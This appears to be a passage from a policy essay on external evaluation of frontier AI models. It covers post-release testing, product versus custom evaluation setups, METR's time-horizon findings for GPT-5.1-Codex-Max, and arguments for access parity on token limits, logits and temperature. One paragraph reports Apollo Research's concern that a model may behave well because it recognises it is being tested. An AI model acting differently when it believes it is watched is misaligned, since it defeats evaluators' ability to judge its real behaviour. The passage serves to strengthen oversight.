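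Testing models after release avoids some of the secrecy and time pressure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, based METR's November capability update on public models. Other teams can buy access to the same models and check the results. But the results come too late to affect the release decision, and evaluators who use the public interface get only the controls available to customers.

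### The product as a baseline

Developers tend to see the product customers use as the realistic place to start. OpenAI asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, instead of testing only through a stripped-down interface. The Frontier Model Forum argues that evaluators' own tests are most valuable on models that are about to be released or already in use, because the findings then reflect real-world capabilities. It also says evaluators should receive only the minimum information necessary.

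This approach is sound for questions about ordinary use. If a model succeeds only with settings that no customer can choose, the result is a poor guide to what customers will do with it. The product can also bring out more of a model's ability than a simpler test would. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when the software around it used compaction to preserve relevant information, which a basic interface might not do.

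However, METR's tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max show that a product can also lower a model's measured performance. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with its own software, but less than an hour with Codex. The comparison is rough because METR used slightly different sets of tasks and suspects that Codex suits other kinds of work. Still, an evaluator limited to Codex would probably have reported less than half the time horizon METR found with its own software. OpenAI describes Codex as a "common floor" for tests, which leaves evaluators free to add stronger set-ups.

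Apollo Research objects that a model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test, and that evaluators need more than black-box access to find out whether this has happened. It proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluations relied on, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Under the Forum's approach, an evaluator who wants a higher token limit would have to explain why it is necessary, whereas under Apollo's proposal the company would have to justify refusing a limit that its own testers had used.

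Parity is the better rule for effort levels, token limits and numbers of attempts, while the Forum's caution makes more sense for full logits. Apollo Research doesn't seem to consider logits urgent either. It notes that the EU Code mentions them but leaves them off its own minimum list, which consists of raw reasoning, further training, versions with fewer safeguards, tools and the model's internal activity.

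The Forum also acknowledges that temperature can affect results in ways that only repeated tests reveal, which is a reason to let outside evaluators control temperature too.
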